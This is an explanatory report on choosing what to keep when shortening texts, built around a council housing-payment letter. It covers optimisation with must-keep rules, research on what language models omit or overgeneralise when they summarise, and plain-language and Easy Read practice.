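| A | New payment | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | Reason | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| C | Right to a review within one month | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| D | Old rate continues if asked within 14 days | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| E | Regulation | 16 | 1 | 6 |
| F | Duty to report changes | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| G | Recovery of overpayments | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| H | Telephone number | 8 | 5 | 3 |

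With the tenant's weights, the best version is A, C, D and H, which takes exactly 44 words and has a value of 10 + 9 + 8 + 5 = 32. With the council's weights, it is A, B, F and G, which takes 38 words and has a value of 10 + 6 + 9 + 8 = 33. The two versions share only A, the new payment. Each is optimal for its own weights, so a more careful calculation won't make them more similar.

The council's manager gave the review right (C) a middling 5, one point below the reason for the change, and that was enough for the calculation to drop it. Had C scored 7, the calculation would have kept it in place of B. Raising the length limit from 44 words to 50 would also have kept C, because the council's own weights then give A, B, C, F and G. An officer who is unsure how to rank the units may do better to ask for six more words than to argue about the scores.

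### Adding must-keep rules

A must-keep rule keeps a unit whatever its weight. In the knapsack problem, the rule fixes x at 1 for that unit, and the calculation sets x for the rest. Clarke and Lapata (2008), in *Global Inference for Sentence Compression*, used such rules in a program that shortens single sentences by deleting words. The program always kept personal pronouns, and it kept "not" whenever it kept the word that "not" applied to. Without the rule for "not", a program could turn a sentence about young people who don't have fathers into one about young people who do.

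The table shows how different rules change the letter and gives each version's value under both sets of weights. The tenant and the manager scored the units separately, so a point in one column isn't necessarily worth a point in the other.

| Weights used and rule | Units kept | Words | Value to the council | Value to the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council's, no rule | A, B, F, G | 38 | 33 | 21 |
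| Council's, C must stay | A, C, F, G | 42 | 32 | 26 |
| Council's, C and D must stay | A, B, C, D | 44 | 23 | 31 |
| Tenant's, no rule | A, C, D, H | 44 | 20 | 32 |

Requiring C lowers the council's score by only one point, because C replaces B, so the rule is hard to argue against. Requiring both C and D lowers the score by ten points. Together they use 26 of the 44 words, which leaves room for the payment and the reason but not for the duty to report changes or the warning about overpayments. The shortened text then includes nearly everything the tenant's own weights would have selected, but it omits the two units the council ranked highest after the payment.

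Calculating what the letter loses under each rule is probably the most practical use of the method. People who would struggle to defend a score of 5 over a score of 6 can still say whether the 14-day rule justifies leaving out the duty to report changes. The calculation also shows the risk of adding rules freely. Rules for C, D and E would take up 42 words and leave no room for any other unit, so the letter would tell the tenant how to challenge the decision but not what it was.

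Rigid rules can also cause problems. Clarke and Lapata acknowledge that theirs block some good shortenings, such as cutting "this is not appropriate behavior" to "this is not appropriate". Another of their rules deletes everything in brackets because they assume it is unimportant. In the council letter, that rule would change "regulation 12(3) of the Housing Payments (Changes in Income) Regulations 2024" to "regulation 12 of the Housing Payments Regulations 2024", making the citation wrong.

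### When units depend on each other

Adding up weights assumes that a unit is worth the same whatever else the text contains. Gillick and Favre state this assumption, but it is false in the council letter. The 14-day rule (D) reads "If you ask within 14 days, the old rate continues until the review ends." Without C, the tenant has to guess what to ask for and what the review is.

This causes trouble if somebody adds a must-keep rule for D alone, perhaps because it has the earlier deadline. The best version by the council's weights is then A, D, F and G, with 44 words and a value of 29. Its value by the tenant's weights is 25, but that includes the full 8 points for a sentence the tenant may not be able to use.

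Clarke and Lapata had the same problem with adjectives and the nouns they describe, and solved it with a condition that a program can check. If a shortened sentence keeps the adjective, it has to keep the noun as well. For the letter, the equivalent is:

x for C − x for D ≥ 0

This condition allows C without D, but not D without C. A rule that D must be kept therefore keeps C too, and the council's best version is again A, B, C and D.

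Dependence can work the other way, when one unit makes another unnecessary. In the weather example from Graves and colleagues, a reader who learns of a typhoon already expects high winds, heavy rain and low visibility, so a summary can leave those out. The effect is weaker in the letter, where a tenant who reads that overpayments will be recovered might work out that changes in income need reporting, so F is worth a little less when G is present. Scores for single units can't represent this, and scoring every pair would take 28 more judgments for eight units.

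### Full and blurred versions of a unit

The basic knapsack also can only keep or drop each unit. It doesn't cover oversimplification, where a unit stays in a vaguer form that takes up less space. Gillick and Favre extended their model to cover shortened sentences. They considered adding every shorter version of a sentence as another item and allowing at most one version into the summary, but a sentence can have too many shorter versions to list. Instead, they divided each sentence into parts that the program could remove, replace or use as a separate sentence. The program chose these edits at the same time as it chose what to include.

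In their test, the extension didn't help. The Pyramid score fell from 0.345 to 0.323, and ratings of the language fell from 2.48 to 2.02. The program could change sentences only according to fixed rules. A current language model would write far better short versions, but someone would still have to decide how much a blurred unit is worth.

The vague version of C, "You can ask us to look at this again", saves three words by leaving out the one-month limit. In this example, the council gives it a weight of 4, one less than the full version, and must-keep rules cover both the review and the 14-day rule. If either version of C satisfies the review rule, the best choice is now A, D, F and the vague C, because the three words saved make room for F, which the council values highly. This choice has 43 words and a value of 25 instead of 23.

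The only deadline left in this letter is the 14 days, so a tenant who misses it may well conclude that it is too late to ask for a review, even though the right to one lasts a month. A checker who looks only for a mention of the review will still pass the letter. A must-keep rule therefore has to specify which details of a unit must be kept, and for C these are the review and its one-month deadline.

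## What language models keep when nobody tells them

A housing officer who pastes the council letter into a chatbot and types "shorten this to 44 words" sets the length but doesn't say which information matters most. The model then ranks the information itself, though it may not store the ranking as a list. Researchers can reconstruct the ranking from what remains as the text gets shorter, much as the Pyramid method reconstructs people's priorities from the summaries they write.

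### Working out the ranking from summaries

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) had 13 models summarise texts in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The prompt gave the word limit but did not mention the reader or the purpose. If a model drops the least important content first, the 10-word summary contains what it treats as most important.

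The texts were 200 abstracts of randomised medical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language technology, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. The researchers wanted texts with few summaries in common training data, so that the models couldn't just follow familiar examples. They then measured in four steps what the models kept.

1. GPT-4o read summaries of different lengths and wrote questions that most texts of that kind would answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?"
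2. Software grouped questions that asked for the same thing, and the researchers merged the remaining overlaps by hand. This left 21 questions for the trial abstracts and 10 to 14 for each of the other kinds of text.
3. A smaller model answered each question from the full text and split the answer into single claims. An answer from a trial abstract had six or seven claims on average, and an answer from a meeting had about 30.
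4. Another program checked which of those claims each summary supported. The share that survived is the question's score at that length.

The method might give the results below for the council letter. The full answer to "How can the tenant challenge the decision?" contains four claims: the tenant can ask for a review, has one month to ask, can keep the old rate until the review ends, and must ask within 14 days to keep it.

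| Word limit | Units kept | What is the new payment? | Why did it change? | How can the tenant challenge the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | A, B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 44 | A, B, C, F | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 88 | All | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This invented model ranks the payment first, the reason second and the challenge third. Its 44-word version includes the review and the month but leaves out the old rate and the 14 days, so half of the answer is missing.

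Even 10-word summaries of the real trial abstracts scored well on the study's topic and the condition being treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts covered them fairly consistently.

Models also differed in how much they fitted into the same space. At 200 words, GPT-4o's summaries of trial abstracts kept 81% of the claims on average, while summaries of similar length by Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, kept 71%.

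### Stable behaviour and unreliable self-description

When Trienes and colleagues repeated the summaries five times, each model ranked the questions in almost the same order every time. The average correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. A high correlation is expected, though, because the scores are averages over many documents and chance differences between single summaries mostly cancel out. Even summaries made of randomly selected text scored 0.92.

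A stricter comparison measured whether two runs of the same model kept the same individual claims. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was about 0.80 for trial abstracts and about 0.75 for the other texts. An officer who used the same model to shorten a letter twice would therefore probably get much the same content, with some changes among the less prominent claims. Agreement fell slightly as the summaries got longer. People also agree most on very short summaries.

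The researchers also asked the models directly how important each question was, on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings correlated only weakly with what the same models did when they summarised. The average correlation was 0.33, ranging from 0.12 for OLMo, a small open model, to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini. The ratings also varied more between repeats than the models' summarising behaviour did, with an average correlation of 0.45, although GPT-4o reached 0.76.

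If the officer had asked one of these models what was essential in the letter before having it shorten the text, a sensible answer would have been poor evidence that the shortened version would keep those points.

### How the models' choices compare with experts'

Eighteen people with relevant training rated the same questions for importance. Three physicians rated the questions for the trial abstracts, and five researchers or graduate students did so for each of the other kinds of text. The average correlation between the models' summarising behaviour and the experts' ratings was 0.24.

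The experts often disagreed with one another too. Their average correlation was 0.60 for meetings, 0.46 for trial abstracts, 0.26 for related-work sections and 0.16 for astrophysics discussions. Because the five astrophysicists barely agreed with each other, no model could agree closely with all of them.

Randomly selected text reached a correlation of 0.22 with the experts, almost as high as the models' 0.24. Random selection involves no judgment about importance, so its correlation probably reflects how much space each topic takes up in the source. The comparison also used the 200-word summaries, and the trial abstracts averaged only 290 words, so the models had to leave out relatively little. The models' 0.24 is therefore weak evidence that they choose badly, but better evidence that their choices, measured this way, show little expert judgment.

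The individual questions are more informative. The table shows some of Trienes and colleagues' examples for trial abstracts, with the summarising behaviour converted to the same five-point scale as the ratings.

| Question about the trial | Score from the summaries | Model's rating when asked | Physicians' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the main outcome? | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| How did the treated and control groups compare? | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
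| What significant statistical results are there? | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| How were the participants selected and divided? | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| What does the study recommend or imply? | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

All three physicians gave the statistical results the top rating, and one said physicians mainly look for these. The summaries gave much more prominence to the study's recommendations, which the physicians rated low. One of them thought readers should work out the implications themselves. A doctor who relied on such a summary would get the study's recommendations without the figures needed to judge them.

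Part of this gap may come from the scoring. A statistical answer can contain many separate figures, and a summary that gives only the most important one scores low. But on every row of the table, the model's ratings were closer to the physicians' than its summaries were. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on the three kinds of text for which the researchers measured both (all but the meetings). Its ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.44 to 0.56, compared with 0.24 to 0.25 for its summaries. On those texts, the experts' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.29 with one another. GPT-4o could apparently state a reasonable order of importance, but didn't follow it when it shortened a text.

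### What newer models do

These 13 models date from 2024 or earlier. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters to an LLM?*, used a similar method on seven models, the newest of which was DeepSeek-V3.1 from 2025. They generated ten summaries of each text, from 10 to 100 words long, and counted how many of the ten contained each word. The texts were news articles, chat conversations and French call-centre dialogues.

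The models ranked words in broadly similar ways, but quite differently from older programs that counted words or took the opening of the article. Names and central events scored highest, and supporting detail scored in the middle. Models from the same developer tended to be most alike, especially on news. Trienes and colleagues had found no consistent similarity within model families, but they compared claims instead of words. Comparing words is a cruder test because "if", "until" and "unless" score low in any text, and a summary can keep every name but lose the condition that one of these words introduced.

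A test of 2026 models had more favourable results. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) used 120 web documents in which at least 12 readers had each highlighted passages for their own use. Both researchers work for Glasp, the company behind the highlighting service. They had models rank the sentences by importance and kept the top fifth. People tend to highlight early and long sentences, so a program could do well just by picking those. To rule this out, the researchers compared each popular sentence with less popular ones of similar length and position in the same document.

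GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the sentences popular with readers and 19.9% of the comparable ones. It predicted readers' choices about as well as a single other reader's highlights did, and Claude Opus 5 predicted them better. A word-counting method from 1958 had roughly half of GPT-5.4's advantage.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe acknowledge that their result seems to contradict the weak agreement with experts found in 2025, but they don't resolve the conflict. Differences between the tasks may explain much of it. Nakayashiki and Watanabe asked for an explicit ranking, a task GPT-4o also did well on, and didn't test whether the models follow that ranking when they rewrite a text. Ordinary readers' highlights may also be easier to predict than specialists' ratings.

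The wording of the request also mattered. The model's advantage was about half as large when the researchers asked which sentences a typical reader would highlight as when they asked it to rank sentences by importance for compression. This is surprising because the highlighting prompt described the actual test. Naming the audience doesn't necessarily bring the model's choices closer to that audience's.

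A model that keeps the passages readers often highlight may still shorten a council letter badly. Readers highlight what interests them on pages they chose to visit, and few people highlight a 14-day deadline unless it applies to them.

### Limits and conditions

A model can keep a claim but drop the part that limits it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the studies supported. For example, a trial may find that a drug helped the adults under 60 who took part, and a summary may state that the drug helps patients.

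DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Most models drew broader conclusions than the original even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse. The newest models tested were from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current systems. But the trend gives no reason to assume that newer models solve the problem by themselves.

An instruction to be accurate may not help because it doesn't specify what kind of error to avoid. "The drug helps patients" is true of some patients, and each word comes from the study, but the sentence omits the limit to those patients. This is oversimplification, as with "arm function" in *INFOLOSSQA*.

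Unit D of the council letter is the most at risk from shortening. A model could save six words by cutting "If you ask within 14 days" and keeping "the old rate continues until the review ends". The result reads well but omits the deadline, so a tenant who asks for a review in the third week would expect the old rate and not get it. Deleting all of D would leave the tenant uninformed, but this version could lead them to spend money they won't receive.

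### Position in the source

Where a point appears in a long document can affect whether a model's summary includes it. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2026) asked eight small open models to summarise 1,049 Canadian court opinions, each in a set number of words. The opinions averaged about 4,400 words. Annotators had marked the sentences that stated the legal issue, the court's reasons or its conclusion. These made up less than 8% of the opinions but about two thirds of the human-written summaries.

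The models drew mostly on the beginning and end of a court opinion, while the human summaries had no fixed pattern. The later the key arguments came on average, the fewer of their facts the models included, though the relationship was weak. The models also covered conclusions better than issues or reasons. This was true even among arguments in similar positions, so the placement of conclusions at the end of opinions doesn't fully explain the difference.

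Between 28% and 47% of the key facts were missing from the summaries, depending on the model, and only 3% to 6% were wrong. Someone who checks such a summary only for false statements will therefore miss most of what is wrong with it. An LLM judge did the counting, and LLM judges can overlook omissions, but a second judge found the same pattern in a sample of 100 opinions. The models were much smaller than the leading chatbots, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training).

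Larger models also favor certain parts of a text. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, matching each summary sentence to the chapters it described. The Wikipedia summaries covered the novels fairly evenly, but those by most of the models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, concentrated more on the ending. Adding Wikipedia's guidelines for plot summaries to the prompt made little difference.

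The models leaned towards the ending more than people did when they had the full text, but not when they had only the title and author and relied on what they had learned in training. This suggests that the way they process long texts is partly responsible, though some of the emphasis may be a defensible choice, since endings matter in novels. The effect on coverage was modest for the best models. GPT 5.4 left out 17% of the chapters entirely, compared with 22% for the human writers and 35% to 45% for the smaller models.

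Length also makes selection harder. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries of scientific papers scored higher for informativeness than the models' summaries, by 0.18 points for the shortest third of the papers and 0.54 for the longest third.

None of this should matter much for an 88-word letter, which a model can easily process in full. It matters more if the officer uploads a 60-page housing policy and asks for two pages. The model is more likely to leave out an exception in the middle of that document than the same exception in the opening summary.

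### Deletion that nobody asked for

Models also lose content when they have no length limit. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields of work, including accounts, recipes and subtitles. Each task came with a second task that reversed it. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger, so any difference showed damage.

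After ten such pairs of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had lost or damaged an average of 25% of the content. The average for all 19 models was 50%. The document stayed almost intact for long stretches, and most of the damage came from occasional large failures.

The researchers separated deletion from other damage by counting elements, such as ledger entries or recipe ingredients, before and after the edits. They classed missing elements as deletion and elements that remained but were wrong as corruption. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage in two of the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22% to 27% in Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The stronger models also did less damage overall, so the gap in the amount deleted was even larger than the gap in these percentages.

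The size of the contrast depends partly on the method. When the researchers instead labelled individual failures by type, deletion made up 43% of them for GPT-4o and 28% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Better models delete proportionally less under both methods.

The tasks excluded any edit that must lose content, such as shortening, so the test doesn't show what a model would cut from the council letter. It does show that a model sometimes omits content because it fails to carry it over, not because it ranked that content lower. Laban and colleagues point out that people may notice deletions more easily than corruption because the document shrinks. An officer who asked for a shorter letter can't use that clue, because the letter was supposed to shrink.

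### Where the ranking comes from

Part of a model's ranking probably comes from the people who rate texts during its training. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) describes an early, well-documented example. People chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. One model learned to predict their choices, and another then learned to write summaries that the first scored highly.

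To evaluate the results, raters also scored summaries for "coverage", or how well each one conveyed the important information in the post. Like "keep everything important" in a prompt, that instruction doesn't say what counts as important. The raters were reading about strangers' problems and lost nothing if a summary left out a detail that the person in the post needed. Training on such raters' choices teaches a model what people in that position tend to prefer.

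Much less is public about current practice. Developers publish general principles for how their models should behave, but seldom the detailed instructions they give raters for tasks like summarising. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a current model's tendency to keep conclusions and drop figures comes from raters' preferences, the texts it learned from or something else. The similarities that Zhou and colleagues found between models from the same developer are consistent with any of these explanations, since such models usually share both data and training methods.

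Some tools learn what to keep from another model. LLMLingua-2, which shortens documents before a language model reads them, was trained on labels produced by GPT-4. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's test, it kept 20.5% of the sentences that readers had most often highlighted, compared with 19.6% for random selection. They set it to choose whole sentences, although it was designed to remove individual words, and it was trained on meeting transcripts rather than web pages. Those mismatches may explain its poor result better than GPT-4's labels do, but a user who saw only the shortened text would not know about the mismatches or the labels.

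## Plain language and Easy Read: how producers decide what to keep

Professional producers of plain language and Easy Read texts work from written guidance, most of which covers style, such as short sentences and large type. The guidance on what to include is brief, and it starts from what the reader needs rather than what the source text contains.

### ISO's rules for selecting content

The rules described here come from the final draft of ISO's plain language standard, which national standards bodies voted on in early 2023. Only that draft is openly available, and the published wording may differ slightly.

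Authors first find out who their readers are, including how well they read and how much they know about the subject. They can interview or survey readers, or draw on research and earlier correspondence. They then work out why people will read the document, for example to follow instructions, to decide whether to do something, or to learn what the author wants them to do. They also consider the circumstances, such as how much time readers will have and their emotional state.

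Authors choose the content only after that. They list the questions readers need answered and leave out anything readers don't need, but they must not "hide or leave out content that readers need to know".

A tenant who opens the council letter probably wants to know the new payment, the reason for it, how to challenge it, what to do now and whom to ask. Every unit except the regulation (E) helps answer one of these questions. ISO's method therefore removes only E, which leaves 72 words when the budget is 44. Its content rules don't cover cases where readers need more than will fit.

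They do cover conflicts between different kinds of reader. ISO's example is an income tax form, where the taxpayer is the primary audience and the tax agency the secondary one. If their needs conflict, the primary audience's needs come first. For the council letter, this favours the version based on the tenant's weights (A, C, D and H) over the one based on the council's (A, B, F and G). The council's interests still count, because ISO also tells authors to consider their own purposes and accepts that these sometimes determine what they include.

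The priority rule doesn't help when two members of the primary audience need different things from the same letter. A tenant whose income hasn't risen needs the reason (B) to spot the council's mistake. Another tenant, whose income did rise, may find the duty to report further changes (F) more useful.

### Easy Read and US federal guidance

Inclusion Europe's standards, which the organization dates to 2010, give similar advice about content in simpler words. They also tell writers to put important information at the beginning, in bold or in a box, and let them repeat it.

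The two sets of guidance differ more on who chooses the content. ISO has authors study their readers and then test the document on them. Inclusion Europe tells producers always to involve people with intellectual disabilities, for example in deciding "what to say on a subject". Readers who take part at that stage can object to a proposed cut, which they may never learn about if they only test the finished text.

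The US Federal Plain Language Guidelines help agencies follow the Plain Writing Act of 2010, which requires them to communicate in a way the public can understand. According to Kumar, Glazko and colleagues, in *Beyond Readability Metrics*, the guidelines aim for a US sixth- to eighth-grade reading level. Software can check reading level quickly, but it has no bearing on which content to keep. In its draft, ISO instead judges plain language by how successfully readers can use a document, rather than by "mechanical measures such as readability formulas".

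### What practitioners found wrong with AI drafts

Kumar and colleagues held focus groups in August and September 2025 to study how practitioners do this work. The 11 participants came from three American disability organisations: a state council on developmental disabilities, a regional group that rewrites bills and ballot measures, and a national network of university centres.

All three organisations put accuracy first, but they work towards it in different ways. At the regional group, two analysts review each text, and staff copy the original wording underneath the simplified version so that anyone can compare the two. The national network writes in groups, with disabled people as co-leaders. The practitioners who used AI treated its output as a first draft that a person had to check in full. The regional group had stopped using AI for policy texts because checking the drafts took more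 effort than they saved.

Five of the practitioners then thought aloud as they reviewed GPT-4o's versions of 12 documents that their organisations had already simplified. The prompt's instructions were not to summarise, not to remove legally, medically or procedurally important content, and to define any technical term that had to stay. It included no length limit.

| Concern | Share of documents | Number out of 12 |
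|---|---|---|
| Missing definitions | 92% | 11 |
| Accuracy, such as a changed meaning | 42% | 5 |
| Unsuitable structure | 33% | 4 |
| Information erasure | 25% | 3 |

"Information erasure" covers details that the practitioners considered necessary but GPT-4o had omitted or condensed. It was the least common concern, but it arose in a quarter of the documents, even though the prompt prohibited it and GPT-4o had all the space it needed. GPT-4o also defined none of the 54 technical terms that the practitioners identified as needing explanation. Twelve documents are too few for precise rates, and newer models may follow such a prompt better.

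One of the accuracy problems concerned a murder statute that described an unlawful killing by an act "imminently dangerous to another and evincing a depraved mind". GPT-4o's version said the law "covers serious crimes like kidnapping, robbery, and more". It left out both elements that defined the offence, the danger of the act and the killer's state of mind, and listed other crimes instead. The new sentence is easy to read, and someone who has never seen the statute has no reason to doubt it.

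The regional group's staff don't accept "and more", the last two words of that sentence, in a simplified text. They want the writer to list and explain every item the phrase stands for. In the council letter, "You can ask for a review and more" would replace the 14-day rule with two words that no tenant could act on. A checker might still count the 14-day rule as covered, since "and more" could include it.

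These organisations are generally willing to use the space needed to list everything. Kumar and colleagues report that completeness usually outweighs brevity when the stakes are high. The housing officer could also ask for a longer letter, but the rule helps little if the 44-word limit is fixed.

### Why a readability score rewards deletion

Kumar and colleagues also collected 33 documents, each paired with a plain-language version that an organisation had written. Eight pairs came from the state council and 11 from the regional group. The rest were public materials from the Autistic Self Advocacy Network and the Center for Democracy & Technology.

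They scored each text with 28 measures, including the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, a formula that estimates the school grade needed to read a text. The originals averaged grade 14.7 and the plain-language versions 10.2. Published guidelines set targets between grades 3 and 8. Ten of the 33 versions reached grade 8, one reached grade 6 and none reached grade 5. The regional group aims for fourth or fifth grade, but its versions averaged 11.1, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to legal terms that the texts needed for accuracy.

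The formula uses only two properties of a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Neither property depends on the information in the text. The table shows the formula's results for two units of the council letter, with numbers counted the way people read them aloud.

| Wording | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| If you ask within 14 days, the old rate continues until the review ends. | 14 | 1.43 | 6.7 |
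| The old rate continues until the review ends. | 8 | 1.50 | 5.2 |
| Ask within 14 days. The old rate then continues until the review ends. | 6.5 | 1.46 | 4.2 |
| You have the right to ask for a review within one month. | 12 | 1.17 | 2.9 |
| You have the right to ask for a review within one month. A review means that a different officer checks the decision. | 11 | 1.41 | 5.3 |

Deleting the 14-day condition improves the score by a grade and a half, but it leaves the tenant with a false promise. Splitting the sentence in two improves the score even more and keeps the condition, so a careful writer can sometimes reach a target without deleting anything. But splitting only helps with long sentences. The citation in unit E scores nearly 16, mostly because of the long words in the regulation's name. Replacing those words would make the citation wrong, so the simplest way to improve the score is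 to remove the citation.

The last two rows show the opposite problem. Explaining what a review is makes the letter more useful to a tenant who doesn't know, but it raises the score from 2.9 to 5.3. A writer with a grade 3 target would have to remove the explanation.

This may have affected the test of GPT-4o. Kumar and colleagues prompted the model to include definitions and to write at a sixth-grade reading level or below, but definitions of legal and policy terms tend to contain long words. They did tell the model to put accuracy before the reading level. They didn't test whether it would have defined more terms without a target grade.

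The practitioners considered their documents successful despite the high grade levels, and cited good feedback from their communities. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the published targets miss things that matter to practitioners and readers. That is plausible, since a text full of necessary legal terms can be clear if it explains them. But the texts may also be too hard for many of their intended readers. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test any of the documents on readers with intellectual disabilities, so the study can't settle this.

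### Proposals for AI tools

Kumar and colleagues propose several features for AI tools, based on the practitioners' complaints. If a tool shortens a list of five items to two items "and others", it should alert the editor and require approval for the change. The editor would see this warning before publication, whereas an omission flag shows readers that something is missing. A tool should also highlight terms that probably need a definition and let the organisation insert one from its own glossary, because the model's own definition may be wrong.

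A tool that shows a reading grade should also show warnings about the content, such as "15 technical terms lack definitions", next to it. An editor who deletes a difficult passage to reach grade 6 would then at least see what else the text lacks. Other proposals include showing the source and the new version side by side with every change marked, letting editors accept or reject passages one at a time, and storing each organisation's rules as defaults.

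These are proposals, and Kumar and colleagues haven't built or tested such a tool. The rule about lists would only partly help with the council letter. It would catch "and more", but it wouldn't catch a model dropping the 14-day rule altogether, because that doesn't shorten a list. An editor would have to find that omission by comparing the two versions.

### How producers imagine the text being used

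Producers seldom see people use their texts, so they have to imagine how people will use them. Meltzer, Barnes and Wehbe (2025), in *Easy Read… Easy English… Plain Language?*, interviewed senior staff at 12 Australian organisations that produce simplified information. They aimed for reading levels ranging from grades 1–2 to grades 6–9, depending largely on how they expected people to read the text.

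A few organisations wrote at grades 1–2 so that people could read the text alone, or a supporter could read it aloud without having to reinterpret it. More organisations wrote at grades 6–9 because they expected a supporter to sit beside the reader and explain. They used the text partly to start a conversation and introduce new ideas and words. One participant pointed out that a supporter can go back to the complex version if the person has questions.

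Meltzer and colleagues asked about reading level and pictures, and only indirectly about content, but the same assumption would change what fits in the council letter. If tenants read it alone, the writer has to explain what a review is, which takes ten of the 44 words. If a supporter is there, the writer can leave the explanation to them and use those words for another unit. A supporter can also look up the regulation if the tenant has kept the original letter.

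Some evidence supports the expectation that people will read Easy Read with a supporter. Newman, Fisher and Trollor (2023), in *How do Australian mental health services use easy read*, interviewed 49 people, including staff and people with intellectual disabilities. Four participants with intellectual disabilities valued Easy Read because it helped them to understand information independently, but most people used it with support. However, all the interviewees had some connection with a health or advocacy service. A tenant who opens a letter at home may have nobody to ask, and a text that relies on a supporter's help will then not work for them.

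Some of the Australian organisations treat Easy English as simpler than Easy Read, others use the terms interchangeably, and one used "Easy Read" for what others would call Easy English. Asking a language model for "an Easy Read version" therefore doesn't specify how difficult the text may be or whether anyone will be there to explain it. Meltzer and colleagues recommend that producers state the intended audience on each document, and stating the audience would also improve a prompt.

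Meltzer and colleagues build on research by Deborah Chinn, who interviewed producers of Easy Read health information in the UK. Chinn found that producers often design for a "local audience" they know well, without testing the result on anyone else. Meltzer and colleagues are more sympathetic to this habit, because the organisations they interviewed knew their users closely and tried to serve them faithfully. Problems arise when a producer assumes that the same text will suit everyone else.

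Access Easy English's *Competing factors in Easy Read* (2021), a blog post about Chinn's study, describes two further risks. When an organisation orders an Easy Read text from an outside producer, the producer may have no contact with the readers and has to guess more. Health staff may also prefer not to present options they think are against the patient's interests. If they leave out such an option, they make the decision for the patient, even if every sentence in the leaflet is accurate.

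Chinn and Homeyard (2016), in *Easy read and accessible information for people with intellectual disabilities*, found a related attitude in published accounts of how producers made such materials. Clinicians wrote most of these accounts, and they generally assumed that the expert's knowledge and advice came first and that health information should pass it on. A producer who starts from the expert's message will choose different content from one who starts from the questions readers need answered, as ISO recommends.

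### Whether Easy Read health information works

In *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities*, Wilson, Irvine and colleagues (2026) reviewed 29 studies and found very little good evidence about which choices help readers, even though Easy Read has been in wide use for two decades. Fourteen of the studies examined whether the materials worked, and most of these relied on interviews, observations or feedback. People with intellectual disabilities and health staff often reported better understanding and more confidence, but no study showed a statistically significant gain in knowledge, or a change in behaviour, that was due to the Easy Read material itself.

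The experiments disagreed on whether Easy Read helps readers. A randomised controlled trial from 2020 found no significant improvement in comprehension, whether or not someone helped the reader, and the readers' own language ability predicted the results better. Another randomised study found gains in knowledge that lasted six months, but supporters were present during and after the sessions and may have caused the gains. Most of the 29 studies were small, and about half scored below 50% on the reviewers' quality checklist. The evidence is too weak to show whether Easy Read works.

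The reviewed studies cited 20 different guidance documents, and nine studies that should have mentioned guidance didn't. In 16 studies, some of the Easy Read material was unfit for purpose, for reasons including difficult language, inaccuracies, missing content and biased messages focused on getting patients to comply. Two studies put the average reading age of existing materials at 13 to 14 years, although recent research suggests 8. The finding of 13 to 14 years makes it harder to dismiss the high reading grades of Kumar and colleagues' documents as a fault of the readability formula.

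Simplification can also change how a text addresses its reader. Buell et al. (2024) compared health texts with their Easy Read versions and found that the latter often used less empowering and less inclusive language. "You can ask us to look at this again" is less empowering, as well as less detailed, than "You have the right to ask for a review", because tenants can't tell from it that the council has to agree.

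In Wilson and colleagues' review, 13 studies involved people with intellectual disabilities in developing or reviewing the materials, but only three described working with them from beginning to end. Managers were more likely to do the final review. Wilson and colleagues found no experimental evidence that involving readers improves the materials, but they recommend it on ethical grounds.

### Readers who wanted more

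A few studies have asked readers what was missing. In *Work with us… to make it more accessible* (2023), Douglass, Johnson and colleagues showed four women with intellectual disabilities a range of materials about feeding a baby, including three Easy Read resources. The women pointed out several times that the materials didn't show or explain all the options. One, who chose the name Summer, said, "It also doesn't show you the different ways you can feed the baby".

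This was a single discussion with four people, none of whom had a child. Douglass and colleagues didn't show them longer versions of the resources, so it is unclear whether the producers had cut the missing options or never had them. Still, the women were asking for content that someone shortening a leaflet might cut first, since a text with one option is shorter and simpler than one with three.

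The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, an American group run by autistic adults, opposes using generative AI to write plain language. It pays people with intellectual disabilities to edit its texts, and routinely asks them whether a text contains too much information or not enough. Gross's *Learning How to Write in Plain Language from Self-advocates* describes the first group of these editors, which spent several days in 2019 on a guide to voting. Staff asked them this after each section.

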